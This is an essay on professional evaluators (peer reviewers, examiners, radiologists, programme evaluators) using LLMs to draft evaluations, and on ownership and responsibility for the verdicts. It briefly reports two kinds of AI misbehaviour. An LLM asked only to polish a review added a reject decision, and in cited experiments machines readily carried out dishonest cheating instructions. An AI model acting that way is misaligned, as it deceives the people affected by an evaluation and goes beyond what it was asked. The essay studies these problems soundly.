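# Keeping Professional Judgement When AI Drafts the Evaluation

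## What evaluators do and what they hand to a machine

Evaluation means finding out how good something is and saying why. Some people do it for a living or as a regular duty of their profession. Peer reviewers judge research papers, examiners mark scripts, radiologists report on scans, judges rule on cases, and programme evaluators tell a government or a charity whether its money did any good. All of them are evaluators, and their conclusions, whether scores, grades, diagnoses or recommendations, are verdicts.

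Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many evaluators have let a large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and produces text, do some of their writing. At most, the LLM drafts the whole evaluation, and the evaluator edits and signs it. Whether the judgement is still the evaluator's own depends on which parts of the work the LLM did.

### The parts of an evaluation

The philosopher Michael Scriven, in *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*, defines evaluation as "the process of determining merit, worth, or significance". *The Nature of Evaluation Part I* (Scriven, 1999) explains that an evaluator usually needs both factual premises, about how a thing performs, and value premises, about what counts as performing well. The evaluator then combines them into a conclusion, a step Scriven calls synthesis. A complex evaluation can have several hundred premises, and the value premises often conflict,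 so synthesis takes more than deduction or statistics.

Julian King's *Criteria and standards* explains much the same logic in everyday terms. Criteria are the aspects of a thing that matter to people, and a standard sets how good those aspects have to be. Evidence is what the evaluator observes. The evaluator reaches a verdict by comparing the evidence with the criteria and the standard, and the reasons show how the evidence led to the verdict. King points out that people use criteria and standards even when they go by gut feeling, but leave them hidden. That is fine for buying shoes, but when a verdict affects other people, they need to see the reasons so that a critic can say exactly which piece of evidence or which standard is wrong.

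What a verdict means depends on the kind of standard behind it. Scriven separates grading, which puts a thing in a category such as "acceptable", from ranking, which only places it above or below its rivals. The top-ranked option in a poor field may therefore have almost no merit. A standard can also include what he calls a bar, a minimum that a thing must meet regardless of its other strengths.

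### The job-training programme

In an invented example, a job-training programme enrolled 200 people. Sixty dropped out, and 87 of the 140 who finished (62%) found work. In a comparison group of similar people who never enrolled, 55% found work. The evaluator has to judge whether the programme is effective, and gives the records to an LLM. The resulting draft describes the programme as effective because 62% is more than 55%, but it leaves out the dropouts.

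Every figure in that draft is correct. But the 62% covers only people who finished, while the 55% covers everyone in the comparison group, including people who would have dropped out of a course. With the 60 dropouts included, the rate depends on how many of them found work, which the records do not show. If none did, the rate is 87 out of 200, or 43.5%, well below the comparison group's. If they did as well as the comparison group, 33 of them found work, and the rate is 120 out of 200, or 60%. The two groups' rates are equal if 23 of the dropouts, about 38%, found work.

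The evaluator has to decide whom to count. Scriven would include the dropouts, because for him the main question about a programme is what its effects mean for both the people it touched and those it failed to reach. A training provider might reply that nobody should judge a course by people who left in the second week, and that the useful question is what it does for those who complete it. That question is reasonable, but comparing 62% with 55% does not settle it either, since people persistent enough to finish a course may have been the most likely to find work anyway. The evaluator could defend more than one verdict, but each depends on a judgement about the dropouts that the draft never mentions.

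### The work in order

An evaluator's work runs through seven stages, and they look alike across fields that otherwise have little to do with each other.

| Stage | Peer review | Marking | Programme evaluation | Radiology reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The paper and related work | The student's answer | Records, interviews, surveys | The images, earlier images, the reason for the scan |
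| Taking notes | Doubts about claims and methods | Comments in the margin | Tables of results, themes from interviews | Findings: what is visible |
| Weighing | Is the flaw serious enough to sink the result? | How far do the strengths meet the rubric? | Do the benefits outweigh the costs and side-effects? | Which findings matter for this patient? |
| Deciding | A score and a recommendation | A mark or grade | Whether the programme worked | The diagnosis, or "impression" |
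| Drafting | The review | Feedback to the student | The report | The report, usually by dictation |
| Checking | Criticisms against the paper | The mark against the rubric | Figures against the records | The report against the images |
| Signing | Submitting the review | Returning the mark | Delivering the report | Signing and releasing the report |

Nobody follows the table exactly. Weighing sends people back to reading, and many reviewers find out what they think only while drafting. In programme evaluation, much of the judging comes before the reading. King recommends agreeing criteria and standards with the people concerned before gathering any evidence, partly so that nobody can change them later. Examiners similarly use a rubric, a table of criteria and levels set in advance, but someone still has to apply it. Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, defines an assessor as a person who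 uses "a particular set of criteria to make judgements" about a learner's attainment, a definition Gateway Qualifications quotes in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*.

One person does not always do all seven stages. At a large conference, reviewers recommend a decision and more senior researchers make it. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a radiology department where junior doctors study the images and draft the report, and senior doctors check and sign it. Signing someone else's draft is therefore an established practice, but the junior doctor has looked at the images as a doctor, and the senior doctor can ask them what they saw.

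An evaluator who reads the enrolment list sees the sixty dropouts immediately, probably makes a note, and has to decide what to do about them before writing anything. If the LLM does everything up to the draft, the evaluator's first chance to catch them comes when checking it, and they then have to notice that the dropouts are missing from the page.

### Four degrees of delegation

The lightest form of delegation is polishing, in which the machine improves the prose of an evaluator's finished text and keeps the content the same. Saha, Juneja and colleagues simulated this in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), using real conference reviews from 2017 and earlier. They gave each LLM the review without the paper, told it to preserve the meaning and technical content, and discarded any result more than a quarter longer than the original.

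When they relaxed these conditions, by attaching the paper, dropping the instruction to preserve content or allowing a generous word limit, the LLMs more often added criticisms of their own. In one case the human reviewer had praised the main idea, asked about a detail of the training procedure and suggested an application. The reviewer had asked for help with wording, but the "polished" review included "Decision: Reject" and a request for more detailed experiments. The help stays limited to wording only if the machine has nothing but the review to work from and the evaluator reads what comes back.

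A second degree is expanding the evaluator's notes into full paragraphs. The machine receives a list of points, often with the source material. Saha and colleagues simulated this too, extracting the key points from human reviews and asking LLMs to elaborate on them using the paper and the reviewing guidelines. On average, 163 words of notes became 679 words of review. The evaluator has chosen the main points and usually the direction of the verdict, but roughly three-quarters of the length is new, and some of it will be reasons the evaluator never had. In the training case, the note "62% against 55%, looks effective" would expand into a confident page that still omits the dropouts, whereas the note "what happened to the 60?" would produce a page mainly about them.

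At the third degree the machine drafts from the source material and leaves the verdict to the evaluator. It receives the paper, the script or the records, perhaps with the criteria, and returns a summary, a list of findings or an account of strengths and weaknesses. Much of the AI in radiology reporting stays near this level. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* found that most reported applications standardise terms, extract information or fill templates, and do not produce a diagnosis on their own. A system in Singapore comes close to giving a verdict. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes software that marks each suspected finding on a chest X-ray with a heat map and a probability. The radiologist accepts or rejects each one, and the accepted findings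 go into the report. The radiologists did use their own judgement, removing at least one of the machine's suggestions in 46.7% of the 1,054 cases.

A draft that leaves the verdict blank can still lead readers to one. If a summary of the training programme gave only the 62% and the 55%, nearly everyone who read it would reach the same verdict.

In the last degree, the machine receives the source material and the guidelines and returns a complete evaluation, including the verdict. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) tested a model of this kind in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*. It took in the current X-ray, an earlier one for comparison, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name, and typically produced a report in three seconds. The radiologist then verified and edited the report. The median number of word changes per 100 words of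 draft was 31 for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays.

A machine can also supply the verdict while a person supplies the findings. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* describes an experiment in which an LLM received written findings from brain scans, along with clinical information, and returned the likely diagnosis with its reasoning. This output is much shorter than a full report but includes the decision, so how much a machine writes is a poor guide to how much judgement it has taken over.

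Evaluators sometimes use the comments in an AI draft but not its verdict. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 school teachers who set a task, let an AI system score the answers and write comments, and then reviewed the results. Several liked the comments as a "first draft". They understandably trusted the scores much less, since the system marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on an assignment worth 10 points. These teachers wanted to keep the comments and set the mark themselves, which would hand less of the evaluation to the system.

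An evaluator who reaches a verdict also decides what the question means. Powell (2025), in *Take responsibility*, contrasts asking how many packages a project delivered with asking whether the delivery was effective. People can agree on rules for counting packages, but there is no ready-made method for judging effectiveness, and Powell sees working out what "effective" should mean in the particular case as part of the evaluator's job. The draft on the training programme included this decision too, since it used "effective" to mean effective for those who finished.

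How much a machine does is also separate from how carefully people check its work. In *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms*, Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues (2026) cite Ethan Mollick's division of tasks into those a person keeps, those they delegate and check carefully, and those they automate and do not check. At any of the four degrees, a task can move from the second group to the third without a change in the software.

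### Why evaluators delegate

The most obvious reason evaluators hand work to a machine is how much of it they have. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which publishes full, peer-reviewed papers, nearly quadrupled from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. It also reports that submissions to CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, doubled from 3,182 to 6,730. ICML's main track in 2026 needed 90,822 reviews from about 17,300 reviewers, or roughly five each, and many of the reviewers were authors whom the conference required to serve.

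Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers afterwards, and about half of the 1,311 who answered had used an LLM. Of those users, 73.8% had polished their own text. Heavier delegation was less common. Among reviewers under the more permissive of the conference's two policies, 22.8% had used one to expand notes into full text, 16.2% to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8% to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. These figures are self-reported, and the last two uses broke the rules, so the true shares may be higher.

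Of the users, 76.3% said the LLM had saved them time, and almost as many said it had improved their reviews. Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful uses often blamed their workload, and some said they felt overwhelmed and relied on the LLM more than they had meant to. Language probably plays a part too, since a third of the respondents had spent less than three years at an institution that works mainly in English, and using an LLM to polish their writing has an obvious appeal for them.

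Other fields face the same pressure. The hospital in the Singapore study reported on 145,063 chest X-rays in a year. In that study, the median time to produce a report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds with the AI tools, although the radiologists were seeing the same images for a second time, after a four-week gap, which may have helped a little. Huang and colleagues measured a smaller gain in ordinary hospital work, where the average time fell from 189 seconds to 160. An English teacher in Tian's study said that returning written work usually took two or three weeks.

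Checking an LLM's draft can use up the time saved on writing it, so evaluators who check least save the most time. Of the ICML reviewers who used an LLM, 12.5% said it had made the job longer. One senior researcher who coordinates reviews had avoided LLMs because verifying their work seemed to take about as long as doing it.

Handing evaluation work to a machine carries risks. Over-reliance means accepting AI output more often than its accuracy warrants. For example, an evaluator might sign the report on the training programme because the last ten drafts were fine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine leaves out. It can affect even an evaluator who has the enrolment list open on the desk. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of use, in this case the ability to question who is missing from the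 62% figure.

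## When a judgement is still the evaluator's own

Suppose the funder of the job-training programme asks the evaluator whose judgement the report contains. The signature does not answer that, because people sign things they have not read. A better answer would describe what the evaluator did before signing, and what the evaluator could do if someone objected. Four conditions look plausible:

- The evaluator examined the evidence.
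- The evaluator has reasons, and they support the verdict.
- If the evidence had been different in a way that mattered, the evaluator would have reached a different verdict.
- The evaluator can defend each claim in the report, and revises any claim whose defence fails.

### Testing the conditions

An evaluator can examine the evidence without exercising much judgement. They could read all 200 enrolment records, then sign the LLM's draft because it is well written. Nor does anyone examine all the evidence. The evaluator relies on figures that the programme's staff compiled, and probably never meets most of the participants. The condition that evaluators examine the evidence makes sense only if it means looking at enough of the material to notice when a draft has left out something important.

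Some respondents in the ICML survey by Kim and colleagues objected to reviewers who settle on a recommendation and then use an LLM to justify it. The reasons may be good, but they came too late to affect the verdict. If the paper had been better, a reviewer who had already decided to reject it would have asked the LLM for different reasons.

The condition about different evidence needs more care, because a person who signs every draft unread appears to meet it. If only 40% of the finishers had found work, the LLM would have drafted a negative report, and this person would have signed that instead. Their verdict follows the evidence only because the draft does. A fairer test is whether the evaluator would have noticed if the draft had still given 62% when the records showed 40%. Another is how they would have responded to a draft that reached the opposite verdict from the same records. Someone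 who would have signed either draft without weighing its argument has not judged the programme.

An evaluator who weighs an argument and is persuaded by it has still made their own judgement, just as a judge persuaded by a barrister has. More than one verdict on the training programme is defensible, and a good argument might persuade a careful evaluator of any of them.

*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) uses "authorial warrant" to mean an author's capacity to understand, justify and defend a claim. The article is about research papers, but the idea applies easily to evaluations. The practical test is whether the author can reconstruct the reasoning behind the claim, even if they could not have produced the result from scratch. An evaluator who could not have assembled the comparison group can still have warrant for the 55% if they know how someone chose those people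 and why they resemble the trainees.

Being able to defend each claim in a report is not enough, though. In the original draft on the training programme, the evaluator can defend the 62%, the 55% and the subtraction, but the word "effective" becomes hard to defend once somebody asks about the people who dropped out. So the evaluator also has to be able to defend what the report omits, which requires some familiarity with the records.

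### Provenance and defensibility

Reviewers give two accounts of what makes a review theirs, which Kim and colleagues call provenance and defensibility. The first depends on where the content came from, and one ICML respondent insisted that the analysis, judgement and final evaluation "must always come from the reviewer, not from the LLM". The second depends on whether the reviewer can defend the content. Another respondent thought that a reviewer who could "personally defend every claim in the review" still owned it.

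People also disagree about what provenance involves. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, 17 participants tied ownership to how much of the work the human had done and 14 to whether the ideas were the human's. Others tied it to who had done the thinking. Some participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) felt that they owned a text if it reflected their own arguments, while others wanted to have written it themselves. An evaluator who gives an AI notes to expand supplies the main ideas but not most of the words, so these participants would disagree about who owns the result.

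People can usually defend the judgements they worked out for themselves, but a judgement they can defend may also start from someone else's idea or an LLM's output. Suppose that, unlike in the original example, the LLM's draft includes the point that the 62% ignores 60 dropouts, which the evaluator had missed. The evaluator checks the enrolment list, redoes the comparison with the dropouts included, and changes the verdict. The new verdict is still the evaluator's, because the evaluator understands the point, has tested it and can explain it to the funder. The same would be true if a colleague had noticed the dropouts.

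Or suppose the evaluator visits the programme, talks to a few trainees and comes away convinced that it is not working, but cannot say why. That conviction is entirely the evaluator's own. An experienced evaluator's hunches may be right more often than not, and a good track record is some defence, but it still gives a critic no standard or evidence to dispute. A sensible evaluator would go back and find out what prompted the hunch.

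When a verdict affects other people, whether the evaluator can defend it therefore seems to matter more than where it came from. Its origin still matters when someone wants independent opinions. If three reviewers adopt the same argument from the same LLM, each may be able to defend it, but the editor has only one argument. Knowing the origin also helps in looking for omissions, because whoever goes through the records first decides what is worth mentioning. The ICML survey asked reviewers whether they stood behind their claims, and Kim and colleagues suggest that future studies also measure how much of a review came from the reviewer.

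### Four people sign the same report

Ruth, Tomas, Ines and Karl each evaluate the training programme and, by coincidence, sign identical reports. The verdict is that the records do not show the programme to be effective, because the result depends on how many of the 60 dropouts found work. Each report later includes the sentence "Many participants left because classes clashed with their shifts."

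Ruth read the enrolment list and the forms people filled in when they left. She wrote the report and had an LLM polish it. The judgement is hers on either account of ownership, as long as she read the polished version and confirmed that her meaning was unchanged.

Tomas read only the enrolment list and wrote three notes: 60 people are missing, 23 of them would need jobs to reach 55%, and so effectiveness is not shown. An LLM with access to all the records expanded the notes into the report. The verdict is his, and he can defend it. He can't defend the sentence about shifts in the same way, because he never opened the leaving forms and would have to rely on the LLM. This fits Mirończuk's account, on which a person has warrant for particular claims and not for a text as a whole. Tomas can read the forms to gain warrant for the sentence, or he can delete it.

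Ines received the full draft, including the verdict, and checked it against the data. Whether the judgement is hers depends on how she checked. If she only looked up each of the draft's figures in the records, she would have passed the original draft too, because all its figures were correct. If she started from the enrolment list, saw the 60 dropouts and then looked for them in the draft, she would have rejected the original and has her own reasons for accepting this one. In that case she made her own judgement as much as Ruth did, even though the AI wrote nearly every word.

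Karl skimmed the report, thought it sounded sensible and signed it. He meets none of the conditions. The verdict happens to be good, but he would not have known if it were bad.

Nobody reading the four reports could tell them apart. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) describes this as a problem of evidence. Institutions have long treated an essay or a case note as a sign that its author understood something, but generative AI can produce the document without the understanding. Yao's examples include a student who submits a fluent essay but cannot explain its central claim, and a manager who approves a market analysis without knowing which assumptions make it plausible.

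Suppose the funder calls to say that 30 of the dropouts found jobs, which makes the programme's rate 117 out of 200, or 58.5%. Ruth and Tomas can see immediately that 30 is more than the 23 needed to reach 55%, and consider whether a lead of 3.5 percentage points, about seven people, is enough to call the programme effective. Ines can do the same if she followed the argument. Karl can only give the new figure to the LLM and sign what it returns.

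### Clerks, colleagues and notebooks

Few professionals always work like Ruth. Senior doctors sign reports that junior doctors drafted, scientists put their names to papers containing analyses they could not have done, and everyone uses tools. If those people's judgements are their own, it seems unfair to set stricter conditions for evaluators just because their assistant is a machine.

The way judges work lends support to this objection. In many American courts, law clerks, who are often recent graduates, write the first draft of an opinion, and the judge edits and signs it. Some people criticise the practice, but the parties to a case still treat the ruling as the judge's. However, the judge has normally studied the case and reached at least a provisional view before the clerk starts writing. At the US Supreme Court, the justices vote before anyone drafts the opinion. That resembles what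 Tomas did with his notes. A judge who told a clerk to decide the case and write it up would be doing what Karl did, and people would object to that even if no AI were involved. The comparison with clerks supports some uses of AI drafts, but it does not justify relaxing the conditions.

A judge also depends on the clerk having read the precedents. The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, quoted on a blog by the software developer Willison (2025), argues that a judge cannot rest a decision on "an approximation of previous cases unknown to you". Bryson recommends a system that retrieves specific, well-documented cases, so the objection is to the kind of tool, not to using one.

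An evaluator can question an LLM about its draft, as a judge can question a clerk, and Karl's mistake was that he never did. An evaluator who asks why the LLM left out the dropouts may well get a good answer. The evaluator still has to assess that answer, as a judge has to assess a clerk's. If the evaluator can then explain the point without the LLM, they have gained warrant for it.

Levy (2025), whom Mirończuk discusses, points out that in large scientific collaborations often nobody can answer for the whole paper, and uses this to challenge the idea that AI cannot be an author because it cannot answer for one. Mirończuk replies that each contributor needs warrant only for the claims within their own contribution. This works when several people share a paper, since the statistician can defend what the biologist cannot. But an evaluator who signs alone has no such colleagues, so if Tomas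 cannot defend the sentence about shifts, no co-signer can do it for him.

Mirończuk also distinguishes routine from cognitive delegation, which partly explains why professionals can use many tools without a second thought. Routine delegation, such as formatting, language editing or a mechanical search for references, does not normally affect the substance of a judgement. Delegation becomes cognitive when a person uses the output as a basis for selecting, interpreting, deciding or justifying something. Asking an LLM for a list of references is routine if the author assesses every source and does not assume that the list is complete, but it is cognitive if the author uses the list to decide which studies count.

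In the training example, dividing 87 by 140 is a routine task, but choosing to divide by 140 rather than 200 is a cognitive one. Mirończuk allows cognitive delegation but asks for a check that suits the task, such as consulting the sources or comparing alternatives. An evaluator who lets an LLM choose 140 could work out the range of possible results for all 200 people, then justify using 140 or 200.

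People also delegate cognitive work to other people. An evaluator may accept a statistician's choice of model without being able to improve on it. Yao accepts that modern life depends on this specialisation, and sets a lower standard than doing everything oneself. A doctor need not calculate every risk score by hand, but must know enough to notice an implausible one. People who delegate must also be able to explain what they delegated, why the result should count and how others could challenge it.

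Yao argues that people would still have to judge the goal even if a system could perform every task flawlessly once somebody had set it. A flawless LLM could calculate the employment rate for those who finished or for everyone who enrolled, but somebody would have to decide which rate the funder should care about. Yao assumes without argument that the system has no authority over such choices, so the argument will not persuade a reader who is happy to let a machine make them.

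The objection about tools has a more radical version in philosophy. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that if something outside the head does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the person's thinking. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the mind takes about a second, while turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players turn shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they will fit.

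Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. Otto looks up the address of the Museum of Modern Art, on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers see no relevant difference between Otto's notebook and Inga's memory, so they conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that building "hybrid thinking systems" out of biological and other resources is part of human nature. If an LLM can be part of the evaluator's mind in this way, perhaps its draft is the evaluator's own thinking.

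Otto's notebook is a poor model for an AI draft, however. Clark and Chalmers note that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote down its contents because he had already accepted them. They do not offer these features as a strict definition, but an evaluator has not already accepted the contents of a new draft, and trusting it automatically is what Karl did. In the training example, Tomas's three notes correspond to Otto's notebook. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a category for generative AI between creation that a person directs from within and the extended processes that Clark and Chalmers describe. This seems a better fit, since a draft may contain things its user never had in mind.

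Even if the draft counted as part of the evaluator's mind, the argument would not help Karl much. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto whose notebook wrongly lists the museum on 51st Street, and they say this twin believes it is there. By the same reasoning, a mistake in the draft would become Karl's own mistaken belief. The evaluator's hunch about the programme was in the head all along, and that did not make it easier to defend.

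### Feeling like the owner

Most research on ownership of AI-assisted writing measures whether people feel that a text is theirs, rather than whether its judgements are their own. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), an early study, used GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. Its 30 participants produced postcards from New York in four ways: they wrote one unaided, changed up to 30 words of an AI-written one, chose one of three AI-written ones, and were simply given one. They then uploaded the cards to a website and filled in the author's name.

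People felt much less ownership of the text with all three AI methods than when they wrote it themselves, and changing a few words did not reliably change this. Yet for each AI method only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author. This mismatch is the "AI ghostwriter effect" of the title. Seventeen participants thought labelling AI-assisted text should not be compulsory, one of them arguing that the AI only helps writers express what they mean. In a second study, with 96 people, the mismatch was even greater when participants believed that a human ghostwriter had written the card, so it does not seem to be specific to AI.

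The stage at which AI helps affects how much writers feel a text is their own. In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) assigned 253 people to write a short essay with no AI, with AI help in planning, with an AI draft that followed their own outline, or with AI help in revising. All three kinds of help lowered the feeling of ownership, planning help the least and the AI draft the most, by 1.65 points on the rating scale. People who received a draft credited the AI with 57% of the text and 27% of the ideas, even though the outline was theirs. Those who had help with planning or revising credited it with between 11% and 16% of the ideas. Like an outline, an evaluator's notes leave a good deal undecided.

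The essays in *From Planning to Revision* also improved most when the AI drafted them, scoring an average of 7.27 out of 9, against 5.69 for people working alone. The writers' weaker sense of ownership therefore did not come with worse writing. *Write the bad first draft yourself*, a guide for people who write at work, notes that the essays were only 200 to 300 words long, nothing depended on them, and ownership was measured with a single question. An evaluator whose name goes on a report may feel differently about ownership.

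Other studies suggest that the order of work matters too. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of people writing supportive messages about mental health, one participant described a roughly equal collaboration with the AI and felt most secure writing a response first and then using the system to strengthen it. Two others felt they were cleaning up the system's text. In an experiment that Penn State describes, Lee and colleagues gave about 270 professionals writing tasks like those in their jobs. According to *Write the bad first draft yourself*, people who drafted first and then used AI to refine the text felt about as much ownership as people who worked without AI, while those who pasted in the AI's answer felt much less.

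Feeling ownership of an evaluation is still not a reliable guide to who did the judging. Respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) who had put effort into personalising a model said they still felt they owned the work, and one described the result as "consistent with my voice". Draxler and colleagues found no effect of personalisation on felt ownership, so personalisation may matter only for some people or some tasks. A text can also sound like its user without containing any of the user's reasons. Baumler and colleagues, whose experiment the same guide summarises, asked 81 people to edit AI drafts into their own voice. The edited texts stayed much closer to the model's style than to the participants' own, but participants thought the edited texts sounded as much like them as their unaided writing did.

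An LLM that imitated Karl's style could therefore make him feel that the report was his, even though he couldn't explain the 60 dropouts. Ines might feel like a proofreader and still be able to defend every line. Most of the ICML reviewers who used an LLM reported no change in their sense of ownership, but that doesn't show whether they worked like Karl or like Ines.

The feeling of ownership may still affect what people do later. Respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* also connected ownership with leading the process and making the decisions. The same paper cites research by Seo and colleagues in which people who did not understand their AI-assisted work felt little responsibility for maintaining or defending it. An evaluator who feels detached from a draft might take that as a reason to go back to the records before signing, but feeling attached to it does not justify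 skipping them.

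## Who answers for an evaluation drafted by a machine

Suppose the funder closes the training programme because of the report Karl signed without reading, and the provider that ran the programme asks who is responsible. The provider may want to know who can give an explanation, who is to blame, or who owes compensation, and these may be different people.

A person is answerable for a verdict if they owe reasons for it to whoever is being judged. They are to blame for an error if they caused it, or failed to stop it, through a fault such as carelessness. They are liable if the law, a contract or a professional body can make them pay for the error or punish them for it.

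### What a signature commits the evaluator to

An evaluator who signs a report accepts that the provider may ask about anything in it, or anything important missing from it, regardless of who wrote the sentences. An LLM can generate an explanation of its draft, perhaps a good one, but if the explanation fails, Karl, not the LLM, will have to withdraw the report or face the funder.

Blame depends on how the evaluator worked. A signature implies reasonable care, so Karl is at fault for signing the evaluation without reading it, even though its verdict was sound. Suppose instead that the programme's staff had invented five of the 87 jobs and forged employers' letters to match, and that Ruth had made all the usual checks without discovering it. She would not be to blame for the wrong figure, but she would still have to answer for it by telling the funder how the error got in and correcting the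 report.

Liability depends on the rules of the field. Ruth's contract might require her to redo the work without pay, although she did nothing wrong. A radiologist who misses a tumour may face a negligence claim and an inquiry by a regulator. A peer reviewer who carelessly rejects a good paper will probably face neither, but still owes the paper's authors reasons, usually through an editor.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

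The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour because they control it, which requires being able to predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict it. It would therefore be unfair to blame either of them, and the machine itself can't sensibly be blamed.

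AI drafts fit this argument only in part. A draft has no effect until somebody accepts it, and an evaluator who can read it first does not need to have predicted what it would say. Anyone who opens the enrolment list can see the 60 dropouts, so there is no gap in that case. There might be one if an LLM summarised thousands of pages of interviews and left out a complaint, and the evaluator checked a sensible sample without finding it. Perhaps nobody would be to blame for the omission, but somebody would still owe the provider an explanation, so the gap affects blame and not answerability.

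The fault is often the decision to use an LLM for a task that nobody could check. But the person who made that decision may be a manager who never signs anything.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system is involved in an accident, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little real control. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts blamed the operators, but a light on their control panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

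Matthias worried that there would be nobody to blame, but Elish shows how easily an organisation can find someone. When AI drafts an evaluation, the organisation can blame the person whose name is on it.

### Testing the rule that the signer is responsible

Institutions that allow AI drafts commonly hold whoever signs the evaluation fully responsible for it. This is fair to Ines because she had the records, enough time and skill to read them, and the freedom to change the verdict or refuse to sign. If she had missed the dropouts, she would have been responsible for the mistake.

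Suppose a consultancy gives her 12 drafts a day. In eight hours she has 40 minutes for each, but reading the records behind each one takes two hours, so checking all 12 properly would take 24 hours. The consultancy also sends her only the draft and a table of results, without the enrolment list. If she signs a draft that leaves out the dropouts, the rule makes her fully responsible for an omission that her employer made almost impossible to notice, so its main effect is to decide in advance who takes the blame.

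The evaluator could refuse to sign, and a senior one with other clients probably should. A junior one whom the consultancy pays by the report is much less free to refuse, because she may lose the job to somebody who will sign.

The rule still has a good defence. The provider needs to know whom to ask, and should not have to investigate how the consultancy, the software company and the evaluator divided the work. The signer is also the last person who can stop a bad report. Accepting "the AI wrote it" as an excuse would most benefit the evaluators who checked least. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit took this view in its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*. It declined to adopt a special rule for AI-written briefs because lawyers already had a duty to check their filings, and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence.

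The rule can even help the overworked evaluator. Someone who must answer for a report has a reason to demand the enrolment list, and an employer may find it hard to dismiss an evaluator who says, "I can't put my name to this without the records." Holding the signer responsible does not excuse anyone else, because two people can each be fully to blame for the same error.

These arguments support holding the signer answerable more strongly than they support blaming the signer. The provider can reasonably expect the signer to explain the report whatever the working conditions were, even if part of the explanation is "they gave me 40 minutes and I never saw the list". Blame should depend on what the signer could have done. If an employer sets a workload that rules out checking, most of the blame belongs to the employer, and holding only the signer liable gives the employer no reason to change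 the workload.

### Does delegating make people less honest?

The errors discussed so far come from carelessness, but an evaluator may also want a particular verdict, for example because a programme's managers are paying for the evaluation and hope for good news. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, on whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them.

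In the main task, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by giving it explicit rules, choosing honest or dishonest examples for it to learn from, or setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. About 95% of those who did their own reporting were honest, compared with only 12% to 16% of those who set a goal.

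Whether people have to spell out the lie seems to matter. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that requests to cheat rose when participants could get the machine to be dishonest without telling it what to do. This held whether they chose to delegate or had to. Participants could also hint at cheating in written instructions. One, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

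An evaluator might do something similar. Many who would not type "leave out the 60 dropouts" might type "bring out what the programme achieved", receive a draft built on the 62%, and feel that they had not lied.

The studies only partly support this worry. The huge drop in honesty came from goal-setting, whereas evaluators normally give an LLM written instructions. Participants who wrote instructions did not always ask a machine to cheat more than they asked a human agent to. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* reports a clearer difference in obedience. Machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions, and explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this but usually did not end it. This finding may apply better to evaluation, since a junior colleague asked to hide the dropouts might object. However, the models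 tested are older than today's, and even a more scrupulous model might comply with a request to emphasise achievements, because the request is not obviously unethical.

The stakes also differ. The participants gained money by misreporting a die roll, while most examiners and peer reviewers gain nothing from a particular verdict. Delegation saves them time, which gives them a reason to check a draft less closely but no reason to want it to be false. Evaluators also have to sign the result, knowing that somebody may ask about it, and an experiment with die rolls cannot show how much that restrains them.

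### Two federal judges

In July 2025, two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew error-filled rulings in unrelated cases. Both later confirmed that someone on their staff had used AI.

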